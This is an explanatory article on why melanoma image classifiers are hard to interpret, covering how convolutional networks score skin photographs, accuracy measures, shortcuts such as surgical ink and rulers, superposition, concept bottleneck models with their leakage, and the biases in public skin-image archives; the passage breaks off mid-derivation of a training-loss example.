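# Why melanoma image classifiers are hard to interpret, and how unnoticed shortcuts can drive their predictions

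## What a melanoma classifier does and how it is judged

A melanoma classifier is a computer program that takes a photograph of a spot on the skin and returns a number between 0 and 1, the melanoma score. The program uses a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations with millions of adjustable numbers. A training procedure adjusts these numbers until the scores agree with the known diagnoses for a collection of photographs, without anyone specifying what a melanoma looks like. The resulting classifier can do very well on test photographs while depending on something unrelated to the disease, such as surgical ink, a ruler at the edge of the frame or a hair across the mole, so a good test result does not rule out this problem.

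### Melanoma, moles and two kinds of photograph

Melanoma is a cancer of the cells that make the skin's pigment. *Dermatologist–level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks* (Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues, 2017) reports that melanomas make up fewer than 5% of skin cancers in the United States but cause about 75% of deaths from skin cancer. It also reports that five-year survival falls from over 99% when doctors catch the disease at its earliest stage to about 14% when they catch it at the latest stage.

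A nevus is a benign mole that grows from the same kind of cell as melanoma. It is the lesion (abnormal patch of skin) that people and programs most often confuse with melanoma. International Business Times Australia's *AI Skin Cancer Apps Fail Accuracy Test* reprints the warning signs that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention teaches the public: asymmetry, a jagged border, uneven colour, a diameter larger than a pea, and change over recent weeks or months. Many harmless moles show one or two of these signs.

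A biopsy is used to determine whether a lesion is melanoma. A doctor cuts out part or all of the lesion, and a pathologist examines the tissue under a microscope. Studies usually count a classifier's answer as right if it agrees with the pathologist's diagnosis. Training images are often labeled less rigorously. Many of those that Esteva and colleagues used came from online collections where dermatologists had labeled the pictures by eye, but every image in their final tests had a diagnosis confirmed by biopsy.

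The photographs are either clinical, taken with an ordinary camera, or dermoscopic, taken through a lit magnifier called a dermatoscope that shows structures below the skin surface. Luc Thomas, a professor of dermatology in Lyon, explains in HMP Global Learning Network's *Experienced Dermatologists Continue to Outperform Artificial Intelligence in Skin Cancer Diagnosis* that dermoscopy helps doctors decide which lesions to cut out. Dermoscopy takes years to learn because its criteria have many rules and exceptions.

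### From pixels to a score

Esteva and colleagues used Inception v3, a convolutional neural network designed by Google. Until recently, this type of network was the standard for images.

The program first shrinks the photograph to 299 × 299 pixels. Each pixel is three numbers, for the amounts of red, green and blue, so the network's only input is 268,203 numbers.

The program next applies filters, which are small grids of numbers, often 3 × 3, that slide across the image. At each position it multiplies every number in the grid by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products. Suppose a filter has −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and +1 down the right. Over skin of even brightness, the sum is about zero. Where brightness jumps from 20 on the left to 200 on the right, the sum is 3 × (200 − 20) = 540. This filter detects vertical edges, and it gives the same high value at the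 rim of a mole, the side of a hair and the tick mark of a ruler. The numbers in the grid are set by training rather than by a programmer.

The sums from one filter form a new grid, called a feature map, with high values wherever the pattern occurs. The program sets negative values to zero and, at several points, shrinks the maps, for instance by keeping only the largest value in each small patch. Each new layer of filters runs over the previous layer's maps, so later filters respond to combinations of edges and colours, and even later ones to combinations of those. *What is AI?*, an introduction for dermatologists (Du‐Harpur, Watt and colleagues, 2020), notes that a filter can find its pattern anywhere in the image. The network can therefore use a mark in the corner of the image as readily as one on the lesion.

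After the last of these layers, Inception v3 has reduced the photograph to 2,048 numbers, $h_1$ to $h_{2048}$. The final layer computes a weighted sum of them for each diagnosis $k$ and converts the sums into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$z_k = b_k + \sum_{j=1}^{2048} w_{kj}\,h_j, \qquad p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_m e^{z_m}}$$

Training also sets the weights $w_{kj}$ and the constants $b_k$. Esteva and colleagues trained their network on 757 fine-grained disease classes, including several subtypes of melanoma, and added the subtypes' probabilities to get one score for melanoma.

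Training repeats the same steps. The program computes the scores for some training images and measures how far they are from the correct labels. It then works out, for every weight in the network, whether raising or lowering it slightly would reduce the error, and moves the weight a little in that direction. Esteva and colleagues started with a network already trained on 1.28 million photographs of everyday objects, rather than with random weights, and continued training it on skin images, a practice called transfer learning. They described the inputs as "only pixels and disease labels". Nobody outlined the lesions or told the program which parts of the picture were skin.

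To turn the classifier's scores into decisions, someone has to set a threshold, and the classifier labels every lesion that scores above it as malignant. Lowering the threshold catches more melanomas but also produces more false alarms.

### Counting right and wrong answers

Take an invented test with 50 melanomas and 200 nevi, all with a biopsy result, and one fixed threshold.

| | Classifier calls it malignant | Classifier calls it benign | Total |
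|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Nevus | 40 | 160 | 200 |

Sensitivity is the share of melanomas that the classifier labels malignant, here 45/50, or 90%. Specificity is the share of benign lesions that it labels benign, here 160/200, or 80%. Accuracy, the share of all lesions labeled correctly, is 205/250, or 82%. It is a poor guide here because a program that labeled every lesion benign would reach 80% without detecting any melanomas. Some studies therefore report balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which would be 50% for that program.

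The proportion of alarms that are correct also depends on the mix of patients. In the table, 45 of the 85 alarms are melanomas. If the same classifier were given 2,000 nevi instead of 200, its sensitivity and specificity would stay the same, but it would raise 400 false alarms, and only about one alarm in ten would be a melanoma.

Unlike sensitivity and specificity, the area under the curve (AUC) does not depend on the choice of threshold. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate across all thresholds. AUC also measures how well the classifier ranks melanomas above nevi. Pairing each of the 50 melanomas with each of the 200 nevi gives 10,000 pairs, and the AUC is the share in which the melanoma has the higher score, with a tie counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect ranking. A high AUC means that some useful threshold probably exists, though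 a clinic may not have found it.

### Artefact, spurious association, shortcut, change of setting

The word "bias" is often used for all four of these notions, but a pen mark can illustrate how three of them differ. A dermatologist who plans to remove a lesion may circle it with a surgical marker before photographing it. The ink is an artefact, meaning anything in the image other than the patient's skin or lesion. An artefact may hide part of a lesion, but it does not necessarily mislead anyone.

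If doctors circle suspicious lesions in ink more often than harmless ones, ink and melanoma will tend to appear together in the archive. This is a spurious association, because ink has nothing to do with the disease and the pattern would not hold at a clinic with different marking habits. The association is in the photographs before anyone trains a network on them.

A shortcut is a spurious association that a classifier has learned to use. If the same mole gets a higher melanoma score with ink around it than without, the classifier has a shortcut. Researchers have found this effect, as the section on artefacts describes. Some shortcuts don't involve artefacts. For example, a classifier could depend on sun-damaged skin around the lesion if such skin happened to be more common in the melanoma photographs it trained on.

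A change of setting is a difference in camera, distance, patients or range of diseases between the photographs a classifier was trained on and those it later receives. Du‐Harpur and colleagues describe a network for which one research group had reported an AUC of 0.91. When another group tested it on 100 lesions from the archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), a source new to the network, it correctly diagnosed 29. The two figures measure different things, so the exact size of the drop is unclear, as is its cause. The network may have relied on a shortcut that no longer worked on the new images, or the lesions may have looked unlike anything in its training set. Both problems reduce accuracy, but they require different fixes.

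### How good the classifiers are in late 2026

The claim that a program can match a dermatologist goes back to the 2017 work of Esteva and colleagues. They trained a network on 129,450 images and compared it with at least 21 board-certified dermatologists, who decided from each test picture whether to biopsy or treat the lesion or to reassure the patient. The test with clinical photographs of pigmented lesions included 33 melanomas and 97 nevi. The network's AUC was above 0.91 in each comparison, and most of the dermatologists' results fell below its ROC curve. The test sets were small, however, the researchers had removed blurry and distant images, and the doctors could not question or examine the patients.

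Similar results followed, and by 2020 Du‐Harpur and colleagues wrote that all the published comparisons favoured the networks. They advised caution because researchers had generally trained and tested each network on images from the same source. Thomas makes the same complaint, calling most such contests "kind of unfair to human beings".

*Limits of Artificial Intelligence Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis in Realistic Settings* (Anriot, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared 652 physicians with three AI models on a harder test. Its 1,117 cases came from a training test for doctors and included rare tumours and the uneven picture quality of ordinary practice. Each case had clinical and dermoscopic images, the patient's details and the history of the lesion. Each physician judged random sets of 100 cases. The models were an older convolutional network and two versions of PanDerm, a foundation model,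 which is a large network that learns general features from a huge collection of data before anyone adapts it to a task. PanDerm learned from over 2 million skin images from 11 institutions, without diagnostic labels, according to *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* (2025). The main measure was how often each physician or model picked the right one of nine diagnostic categories. *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (LaGrego, 2026) breaks down the results by experience.

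| Reader or system | Correct among nine categories |
|---|---|
| Older convolutional network | 56.7% |
| Physicians with under 1 year of dermoscopy | 59.1% |
| All physicians | 65.9% |
| PanDerm with clinical photographs and patient data | 66.3% |
| PanDerm with dermoscopic images only | 72.2% |
| Physicians with over 10 years of dermoscopy | 74.2% |

The best system came within two points of the experts, while the older type of network behind the early headlines scored below the beginners. The ranking changes on the simpler question of whether a lesion is benign or malignant. LaGrego reports an AUC of 0.91 for the image-only PanDerm, against 0.78 for the physicians' combined judgement, and a specificity of 94% against 65%. PanDerm's balanced accuracy was 0.82. If that figure and the 94% were measured at the same threshold, its sensitivity was only about 70%, so it would have classified about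 three in ten malignant lesions as benign. The most experienced physicians had the highest sensitivity of all.

PanDerm did worse when given more information, which surprised the researchers. In *Experienced dermatologists outperform AI in real-world skin cancer diagnosis*, McNulty (2026) quotes them as saying this was probably because the model had trained on close-up clinical photographs, while the test contained more distant and cluttered ones. The researchers also noticed that many of the cancers it missed were on the hands and feet, and suspected that public training collections contain too few melanomas from those sites. Most of the patients were of European origin, so the study provides little evidence about darker skin.

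Consumer apps are much weaker. Dermatologists at Northwestern University and Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center tested ten of them on two clinical photographs of each of 193 lesions, 83 of which were cancerous or precancerous, including 20 melanomas. They set targets of at least 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity, the figures in the invented table above. Berliner Zeitung's *App statt Arzt?* points out that these were the researchers' own targets, not official limits. No app met both. According to HealthDay's *Mobile Apps Rarely Meet Thresholds for Identifying Skin Lesions* (2026), sensitivity ranged from 42.2% to 96.4% and specificity from 0% to 80%. For melanoma alone, one app found none of the 20. Two found all 20, but their specificities were 13.9% and 14.5%, so they also flagged most of the other lesions. Trained clinic staff took the photographs, as International Business Times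 Australia notes, and pictures taken at home would probably give worse results.

One informal test suggests that general-purpose chatbots cannot yet replace specialised skin classifiers. In *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis*, a post on his laboratory's website, the dermatologist Lynch (2026) asked each model to choose one of six diagnoses for 200 biopsied lesions. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, leading language models that also accept images, diagnosed 84 and 85 correctly. Inception v3, the design that Esteva and colleagues had used, diagnosed 125 correctly after about twenty minutes of further training on 68,011 skin images. All three did poorly on the 30 melanomas, with GPT-6 Astra identifying 8, Claude Fable 5.1 identifying 11 and Inception v3 identifying 13. Inception v3 gave a harmless label to 14 of the 17 melanomas it missed, while GPT-6 Astra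 called 14 melanomas basal cell carcinoma, another skin cancer, which would at least have kept the patient in care. Lynch removed the test lesions and all other pictures of the same patients from the training data. But the test and training images both came through ISIC, which may have given Inception v3 an advantage it would not have in a new clinic.

One of the 200 test photographs showed a thin melanoma on an ear. Both language models classified it as a harmless warty growth and recommended discharge, while Inception v3 classified it as a melanoma. That answer counts as a success on every measure in this section, because each one only compares the output with the biopsy. The network may have detected the pigment pattern that a dermatologist would look for. It may equally have relied on the lighting, or on some habit of whoever photographs ears at that hospital, and if the other test photographs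 share the habit, its AUC will be just as high. The measures therefore don't show what in the image produced the score. This is a concern for doctors who use the score as a second opinion, and a greater one in the NHS pathway where a classifier can discharge patients on its own.

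## Why the network's reasoning cannot be read from its weights

Anyone with a copy of the network that Lynch trained could repeat the calculation that classified the ear lesion as a melanoma. The network's file holds more than 20 million weights, and the program performs about five billion multiplications with them for each photograph. But a doctor who asks why the score was high wants a reason such as "the pigment at the edge is irregular", and the file contains no such reasons.

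### Learned features have no names

The final layer is the easiest part to inspect. Each of its 2,048 inputs comes from one unit of the network, and anyone can list the units that added most to the melanoma score. Suppose unit 1,307 added the most, with a value of 2.0 multiplied by a weight of 0.8, or 1.6. This helps a doctor only if they know what the unit responds to, and it may not match anything dermatologists have a word for, because training didn't require it to.

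*Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024) describes earlier skin-lesion systems that programmers wrote to mimic doctors' checklists, so each intermediate number had a meaning from the start. With a neural network, researchers have to work out afterwards what each unit's values mean. They often collect the photographs that give a unit its highest values and look for what these have in common. If the top twenty all show a dark lesion next to a ruler, the unit may respond to rulers, to dark lesions, to the two together or to any straight edge. DeGrave notes that a network may have millions of such units, far too many to examine one by one.

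### One unit responds to several things

Many units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) reports examples in a model that handles images and text. One explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by encoding each feature as a pattern of values across several units.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates this with three colours and two units. The same arrangement works for three features of a skin photograph: a blue-white veil (a hazy bluish area that can indicate melanoma), surgical ink and hair. Each feature sets the two units to a different pair of values:

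- veil: (1, 0)
- ink: (−0.5, 0.87)
- hair: (−0.5, −0.87)

Unit 1 has the value −0.5 for both ink and hair, so they cannot be told apart from that value alone. If both are present, the pairs add up to (−1, 0), and unit 2 is zero, as if neither were there. To measure the ink, one multiplies each unit's value by the corresponding number in the ink pair and adds the products. The result is about 1 for ink alone but only 0.5 for ink with hair, because the patterns overlap. This also requires knowing the ink pair, which the file does not list. A real network has thousands of units and an unknown number of features.

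Superposition may not fully explain why some units are polysemantic. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cautions that such units do not prove superposition, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that they also appear in networks with spare capacity. The cause hardly matters to someone trying to read the weights. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), units with a single meaning can also sit in the same layer as polysemantic ones. So even if one unit responded only to rulers, other units could also carry the ruler's influence.

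Researchers have had some success separating the mixture with sparse autoencoders, additional networks that rewrite the unit values as a longer list in which only a few entries are active at once. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that many of the resulting features have a much clearer meaning than single units, and experiments show that some of them influence the output. However, the autoencoder doesn't label the features. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) uses a language model, MedGemma 27B, to describe each feature from five images that strongly activate it, but these descriptions are hypotheses that still have to be tested.

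### The effect of a feature depends on the rest of the image

Suppose every unit did have a name. The weights would still not show whether a feature counts for or against melanoma, because its effect depends on what else is in the photograph. Take a unit that adds two inputs, subtracts 1 and sets negative results to zero:

$$h = \max(0,\ \text{ink} + \text{dark} - 1)$$

Each input is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if absent. The weight on ink is always +1, but adding ink raises $h$ from 0 to 1 in a dark lesion and leaves it at 0 in a pale one. If a later layer gives $h$ a negative weight, ink lowers the melanoma score of dark lesions and doesn't change the score of pale ones. Inception v3 has dozens of layers, and the effect of any early weight depends on all the layers after it.

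Full access to the weights still lets a researcher calculate exactly how the score responds to a small change in any pixel, or overwrite one unit's value and rerun the rest of the network. Researchers can also test whether an existing network responds to a concept they have named, as the section on concept tests explains. These are all experiments on the network, and researchers have to choose what to test.

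### Equally accurate networks can rely on different features

A complete explanation of one network's weights would describe only that network. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained the same network design on the same data several times, changing only the random numbers used at the start of training. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many networks that perform equally well on test images from the same source as the training images.

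An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a clinic puts a ruler next to every lesion with a blue-white veil and next to no others, and a simple classifier computes

$$z = a \times \text{veil} + b \times \text{ruler}$$

In this clinic's photographs, veil and ruler are either both 1 or both 0, so only the total $a + b$ affects the score. The settings $(4, 0)$, $(0, 4)$ and $(2, 2)$ give identical scores on every training and test image. At another clinic that puts a ruler next to every lesion, a harmless mole without a veil scores 0, 4 or 2, depending on which setting training produced. Associations in real data are looser, but a network with millions of weights has many more ways to reach the same accuracy.

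D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of a classifier of skin conditions in clinical photographs, changing only the random starting weights of the final training stage. The versions' accuracy varied more within individual skin types than it did overall. For type IV on the six-type Fitzpatrick scale, the variation was larger than chance would usually produce (p = 0.03, 798 images), but chance could explain it for types II, III and V. The researchers rightly called this result exploratory, since four independent comparisons would produce at least one p-value this low by luck about one time in nine. A similar experiment on photographs of the retina gave stronger evidence. Ten versions of a network for diabetic eye disease varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test set (p = 0.007).

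Surgical ink is a different problem from rulers, as D'Amour and colleagues point out. A doctor may mark a lesion because of something the photograph does not show, such as what the patient said. Ink then carries real information about the diagnosis in that archive, so a network that ignores it will do worse on the archive's own test images. Repeating the training will tend to produce the same dependence on ink. In the ruler example, a developer could train several networks and keep the one that does best on photographs where rulers and veils don't coincide. For ink, the developer has to change the training data or accept some loss of accuracy on the archive.

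### A rule that people can read

Dermatologists also have procedures that they can write down in full. In the ABCD rule of dermoscopy, the letters stand for asymmetry, border, colour and dermoscopic structures. (In the checklist for the public, D is the diameter.) The doctor gives each a number and combines them into a total dermoscopy score:

$$\text{TDS} = 1.3A + 0.1B + 0.5C + 0.5D$$

$A$ is the number of axes, out of two at right angles, across which the lesion is asymmetric. $B$ is the number of border segments, out of eight, where the pigment stops abruptly. $C$ counts the colours, up to six, and $D$ counts structures such as streaks, dots or a mesh of brown lines, up to five. A total below 4.75 means benign, a total above 5.45 means malignant, and anything between is suspicious. Here is the calculation for an invented lesion:

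| Criterion | Count | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetry | 2 axes | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Border | 3 abrupt segments | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Colour | 3 colours | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Structures | 3 structures | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Total | | | 5.9 |

Under the rule, this lesion is malignant. A colleague who considers it asymmetric across only one axis gets a score of 4.6, which is in the benign range, and the two doctors know exactly what they disagree about. The formula also has no term for ink or rulers.

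In *A Machine Vision Approach to Preliminary Skin Lesion Assessments*, McGill, Khreis and Radaideh (2026) compared an automated version of this rule with trained networks. They used 1,000 images, half malignant and half benign, from HAM10000, a public collection of about 10,000 dermoscopic images. A program measured the four criteria and computed the total. The researchers gave these five numbers to simple statistical classifiers, which learned their own way of combining them. They didn't report how well the standard cut-offs worked.

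| Method | Accuracy | Sensitivity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABCD numbers with logistic regression | 59.5% | 62.0% | 0.590 |
| ABCD numbers with a support vector machine | 59.0% | 61.0% | 0.619 |
| Small network trained only on these images | 78.5% | 86.5% | 0.801 |
| EfficientNet-B0, first trained on everyday photographs | 51.5% | 4.0% | 0.615 |

McGill and colleagues conclude that five numbers cannot capture the subtle patterns that the small network learned. That may partly explain the network's 19-point lead, but the ABCD program's measurements were also crude. It recorded streaks whenever it found more than five straight line segments, so a few hairs across a mole might have counted as streaks. The result is therefore weak evidence about how well a dermatologist would do when applying the rule by eye. The program also tried to isolate the lesion before measuring it, while the network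 received the whole picture. Some of the network's lead could have come from the surrounding skin, the lighting or an artefact, and the experiment cannot rule this out.

The study also used only about 200 images per test, so each accuracy figure is uncertain by six or seven percentage points. The lead is too large to be due to chance alone, but the two approaches were probably not tested on the same images. The network's figures fit a test set with 104 malignant lesions, while an even split would give the ABCD classifiers 100. EfficientNet-B0's failure should not count against transfer learning in general, which Esteva and colleagues and Lynch both used successfully with tens of thousands of skin images or more.

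### Networks that name features before diagnosing

A concept bottleneck model is an attempt to combine a network's accuracy with the readability of a checklist. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, divide the classifier into two functions:

$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$$

The function $g$ is a neural network that turns the image $x$ into a list of concept scores $\hat{c}$, for example 0.9 for asymmetry, 0.8 for a blue-white veil and 0.1 for streaks. The function $f$ receives only this list and turns it into a diagnosis $\hat{y}$. $f$ can be as simple as a weighted sum. A doctor who sees no veil can change 0.8 to 0 and run $f$ again to see how much the veil score affected the diagnosis.

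Koh and colleagues found that models with this constraint lost little or no accuracy in two other fields. On knee X-rays, the best bottleneck models used ten concepts that radiologists use and predicted the severity of arthritis with a typical error of 0.42 grades, compared with 0.44 for an ordinary network. On photographs of 200 bird species, the best bottleneck model was wrong 19.9% of the time, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network. DeGrave uses melanoma to explain the method, but wrote in 2024 that he had not seen it in clinical use.

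Skin images rarely come with the labels that a bottleneck model needs. HAM10000 has none for the ABCD criteria, so *SketchXplain* (2026) estimated them with simple image-processing rules before training a bottleneck model on the dataset. The model's asymmetry score therefore approximates the output of a formula rather than a dermatologist's judgement.

The vocabulary may also be too small. In *Multi-Dataset Diagnostic Utility of Clinical Visual Concepts in AI Systems for Dermatology*, Wermelinger, Lionetti and colleagues (2026) gathered descriptions of 20,411 skin cases using 48 standard features, such as scaling or brown colour. A classifier using these descriptions sorted the cases into nine disease groups with an average AUC of 0.856, while the same kind of classifier reached 0.891 using features that a general vision network had extracted from the images. Even a classifier fitted directly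 to the answers reached only 0.94, which suggests that some cases with different diagnoses had the same description. Only 465 of the cases were melanomas and about three quarters were inflammatory diseases, so the size of the gap for melanoma is unknown.

A bottleneck also leaves half of the original problem unsolved, because $g$ is itself a neural network whose asymmetry score may depend on ink or hair. Koh and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a model with spurious associations can still get high concept accuracy if the test images contain the same associations.

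### Leakage

Even when the concept scores are accurate, $f$ may be using something other than the concepts. Suppose $g$ returns 0.80 for a veil without ink and 0.95 for a veil with ink. Both scores correctly indicate a veil, so both count as accurate. But $f$ receives the exact numbers, and it can learn that 0.95 goes with melanoma more often than 0.80 does. Ink then affects the diagnosis through the veil score. Researchers call this leakage, meaning that a concept score carries information beyond the concept itself.

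In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) looked for leakage by restricting the knee X-ray model to one concept at a time. They compared it with a predictor that received the radiologists' own value for that concept. The predictor's error was between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept, while the bottleneck model's was between 0.44 and 0.50 when they trained $g$ and $f$ together. A concept's score should not predict the disease better than its true value, so the scores must have carried additional information about the disease. The bottleneck model's advantage mostly disappeared when they trained $f$ separately on the radiologists' values.

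Leakage can occur even when $g$ is trained first, without reference to the diagnosis, if $f$ then learns from $g$'s scores. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. Their two concepts were "is a four" and "is a five", and they removed every four and five from the data, so the correct answer to both was always no. These answers cannot help distinguish odd digits from even ones, and guessing would be right half the time. Yet a network that received the two concept scores was right 69% of the time. The scores reflect how much an image resembles a four or a five, which differs from digit to digit.

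Replacing the scores with yes-or-no answers removes some of the extra information, but Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could still capture a lot about the data. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace the problem to the training goal, which requires each unit to contain enough information to recover its concept but lets it contain other information too. In the worst case, a unit could encode the whole image. They add a penalty on $I(Z_j; X \mid C_j)$, the information unit $Z_j$ carries about the image $X$ once its concept $C_j$ is known. If the penalty reaches zero, a veil score contains no information about the photograph apart from the veil.

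Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, objects that this can make a model useless in practice, because lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete and a model restricted to them loses accuracy. The paper argues for allowing some leakage as long as the diagnosis still improves when an expert corrects the concepts. It accepts that shortcuts are a legitimate worry but treats them as a problem of neural networks in general. This is a fair defence of the method, but it offers little to a clinic that wanted a bottleneck to keep ink from influencing the diagnosis.

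Low leakage also does not show that a model uses its concepts to reach an answer. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four designs on leakage, which is how much more the concept scores reveal about the answer than the true concepts do. The ordinary bottleneck scored 0.0523 and another design only 0.0017. But the second design predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts, so its concept scores do not affect the answer.

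### Whether medicine needs the reasons

Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) that people should not rely on opaque models for serious decisions if a readable model performs as well. She distrusts explanations that researchers add to an opaque model afterwards. An explanation that matched the model on every case would be the model itself, so any simpler one must be wrong somewhere. She also expects that readable alternatives often exist, because if many different models fit the data equally well, some of them are probably simple enough to understand. D'Amour and colleagues also observed that many models can fit the same data equally well, but they saw this as a cause for concern.

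Her argument requires a readable model of comparable accuracy. Such a model is easiest to find when the data already have meaningful columns, such as age or number of previous convictions. For images, she points to networks that compare parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures, so that a person can look at both. For melanoma, the experiments above suggest that models using named features are currently somewhat less accurate, but McGill and colleagues measured the features poorly and Wermelinger and colleagues had few melanomas in their data. The model must also be as readable as it appears, and because of leakage, a model that uses familiar terms may not be.

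The philosopher Alex John London defends the use of opaque systems in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they are still uncertain how lithium stabilises mood. They had good reason to use both because they could observe the results. Doctors have also adopted harmful treatments because the theory behind them sounded convincing. London concludes that carefully testing a system's accuracy matters more than explaining how it works, and that doctors should use a system only for tasks it has been validated for.

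This argument holds only if the validation resembles the later use. The comparison with drugs is weakest here, because aspirin acts on much the same biology in every hospital, while a shortcut can depend on how one hospital takes its photographs. For example, a classifier might be validated at a clinic that marks 70 of every 100 melanomas with ink before photographing them. If it detects 95% of the inked melanomas and 60% of the others, its overall sensitivity is 84.5%, which looks acceptable. If the clinic then starts using it before a doctor has examined and marked the lesions, sensitivity falls to 60%.

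So validation alone can miss a shortcut, and usually will when the test and training photographs reflect the same clinic habits, as the next section explains. Photographs from a clinic with different habits may reveal a drop in accuracy but not its cause. Reporting the results separately for inked and unmarked lesions would reveal the gap in the example, but the gap could also arise because doctors ink the more obvious melanomas. Scoring the same lesions with and without ink would show whether ink changes the score. London could reasonably count this test as validation too, but someone must suspect ink before running it. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) reports that leakage is similarly hard to detect because it does not directly affect performance.

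A reader can see that the ABCD formula has no separate term for ink, even without suspecting that ink might matter. This advantage disappears if a neural network supplies the values of $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$, because ink may already have influenced them.

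## How an irrelevant mark becomes evidence of melanoma

Surgical ink can come to strongly influence the melanoma score without anyone making an obvious mistake. Doctors handle suspicious lesions differently from harmless ones, such as by marking them with ink, and the difference shows in photographs of the lesions. Training gives weight to anything that helps predict the diagnosis. The developer then tests the classifier on more photographs from the same clinics, where the ink predicts the diagnosis just as well.

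### How suspicion shows in the photographs

*The SLICE-3D dataset* (Kurtansky, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2024) explains that dermatologists normally take dermoscopic images of the more atypical lesions, such as those they biopsy or monitor. Ordinary moles are therefore scarce in most archives. When a photographed lesion is due for surgery, it may already have ink around it or a ruler beside it.

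The way archives establish the diagnosis can strengthen this link. Daneshjou, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Lack of Transparency and Potential Bias in Artificial Intelligence Data Sets*, reviewed 70 studies of AI for skin disease and the image sets behind them. In the sets for the 2016 and 2017 ISIC competitions, the melanoma labels came from pathology, while the labels for benign lesions came from experts who agreed on a diagnosis. So every melanoma had been biopsied, but many of the benign lesions probably had not. If doctors marked the skin with ink and then photographed it before cutting, ink would appear mostly on lesions that someone had found suspicious.

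Differences between clinics can have the same effect. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes a pneumonia classifier that had learned to recognise individual hospitals, for instance from a metal token on the X-ray. Some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others, so the classifier could predict pneumonia reasonably well just by recognising the hospital. A melanoma classifier could similarly rely on a clinic's lighting or camera.

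### What the public archives contain

The ISIC archive is the most widely used public image source, and Daneshjou and colleagues found its images in 28 of the 70 studies. Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, describe it as more than 23,000 images that leading clinics in several countries took with various devices. The mix of diagnoses doesn't match any real population, because melanomas at their natural rate would be too rare to train on. *Targeted Data Augmentation for bias mitigation* (2023) lists hair, black frames, rulers, pen marks and drops of gel among the artefacts in the 2020 competition set.

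HAM10000 was the dataset for the 2018 competition. About 23% of its 10,015 images came from Australia and 2% from Portugal, and other sources included Austria. Daneshjou and colleagues did not find the number of patients, and they note that ISIC data do not include skin tone.

SLICE-3D is an attempt to avoid the usual selection of lesions. At seven centres in the United States, Europe and Australia, patients stood inside a frame with 92 fixed cameras. Software then cropped a 15 × 15 mm square around each detected lesion wider than 2.5 mm. The archive has 401,059 lesions from 1,042 patients, and 393 lesions were malignant, including 157 melanomas. The images resemble cropped smartphone photographs and include the ordinary moles that dermoscopic archives lack.

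Some selection remains. The centres gave priority to patients with a previous biopsy or skin cancer. All the malignant lesions have a pathology report, but only 561 of the 400,552 benign ones have a specific diagnosis. A dermatologist saw most of the others and did not consider them worrying. The archive includes lesions of 2.5 mm or less only if a clinician had tagged them.

The lighting also differs by centre. Of the 115,156 photographs taken in ordinary white light, 114,545 came from New York, and the other centres used polarised light almost exclusively. New York supplied 32% of the images but 44% of the malignant lesions, so white light may be weak evidence of cancer in this archive, although it has nothing to do with the patient's skin. Malignant lesions are nearly eight times as common in the images from Brisbane as in those from Basel, so a classifier that could recognise these two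 centres would have an advantage before it examined any lesion. Kurtansky and colleagues identify lighting as the main technical difference between the images and advise users to take it into account.

Nobody outside the project can make this kind of comparison for most other image sets. About three quarters of the roughly one million images used in the 70 studies were private. Only 14 studies described any patients' ethnicity or race, and only 7 gave any information on skin type. Daneshjou and colleagues want developers to also report the hospital, the camera and how the images were processed, which would at least show where to look for differences between clinics.

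### How training gives ink a weight

Training needs a single number that measures how far the scores are from the labels. For classifiers this is usually the cross-entropy loss. With two diagnoses and $N$ images, it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\,y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\,\big]$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a melanoma and 0 for a nevus, and $p_i$ is the melanoma score. A melanoma contributes 0.11 to the sum if its score is 0.9, 0.69 if its score is 0.5, and 2.30 if its score is 0.1. Training changes the weights in whatever direction reduces $L$.

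Take an invented archive of 1,000 melanomas and 1,000 nevi, with ink on 400 of the melanomas (40%) and 50 of the nevi (5%). Suppose every score starts at 0.5, so the loss is 0.693, and the classifier has a weight $w$ that raises or lowers the score of inked images. The slope of the loss with respect to this weight is

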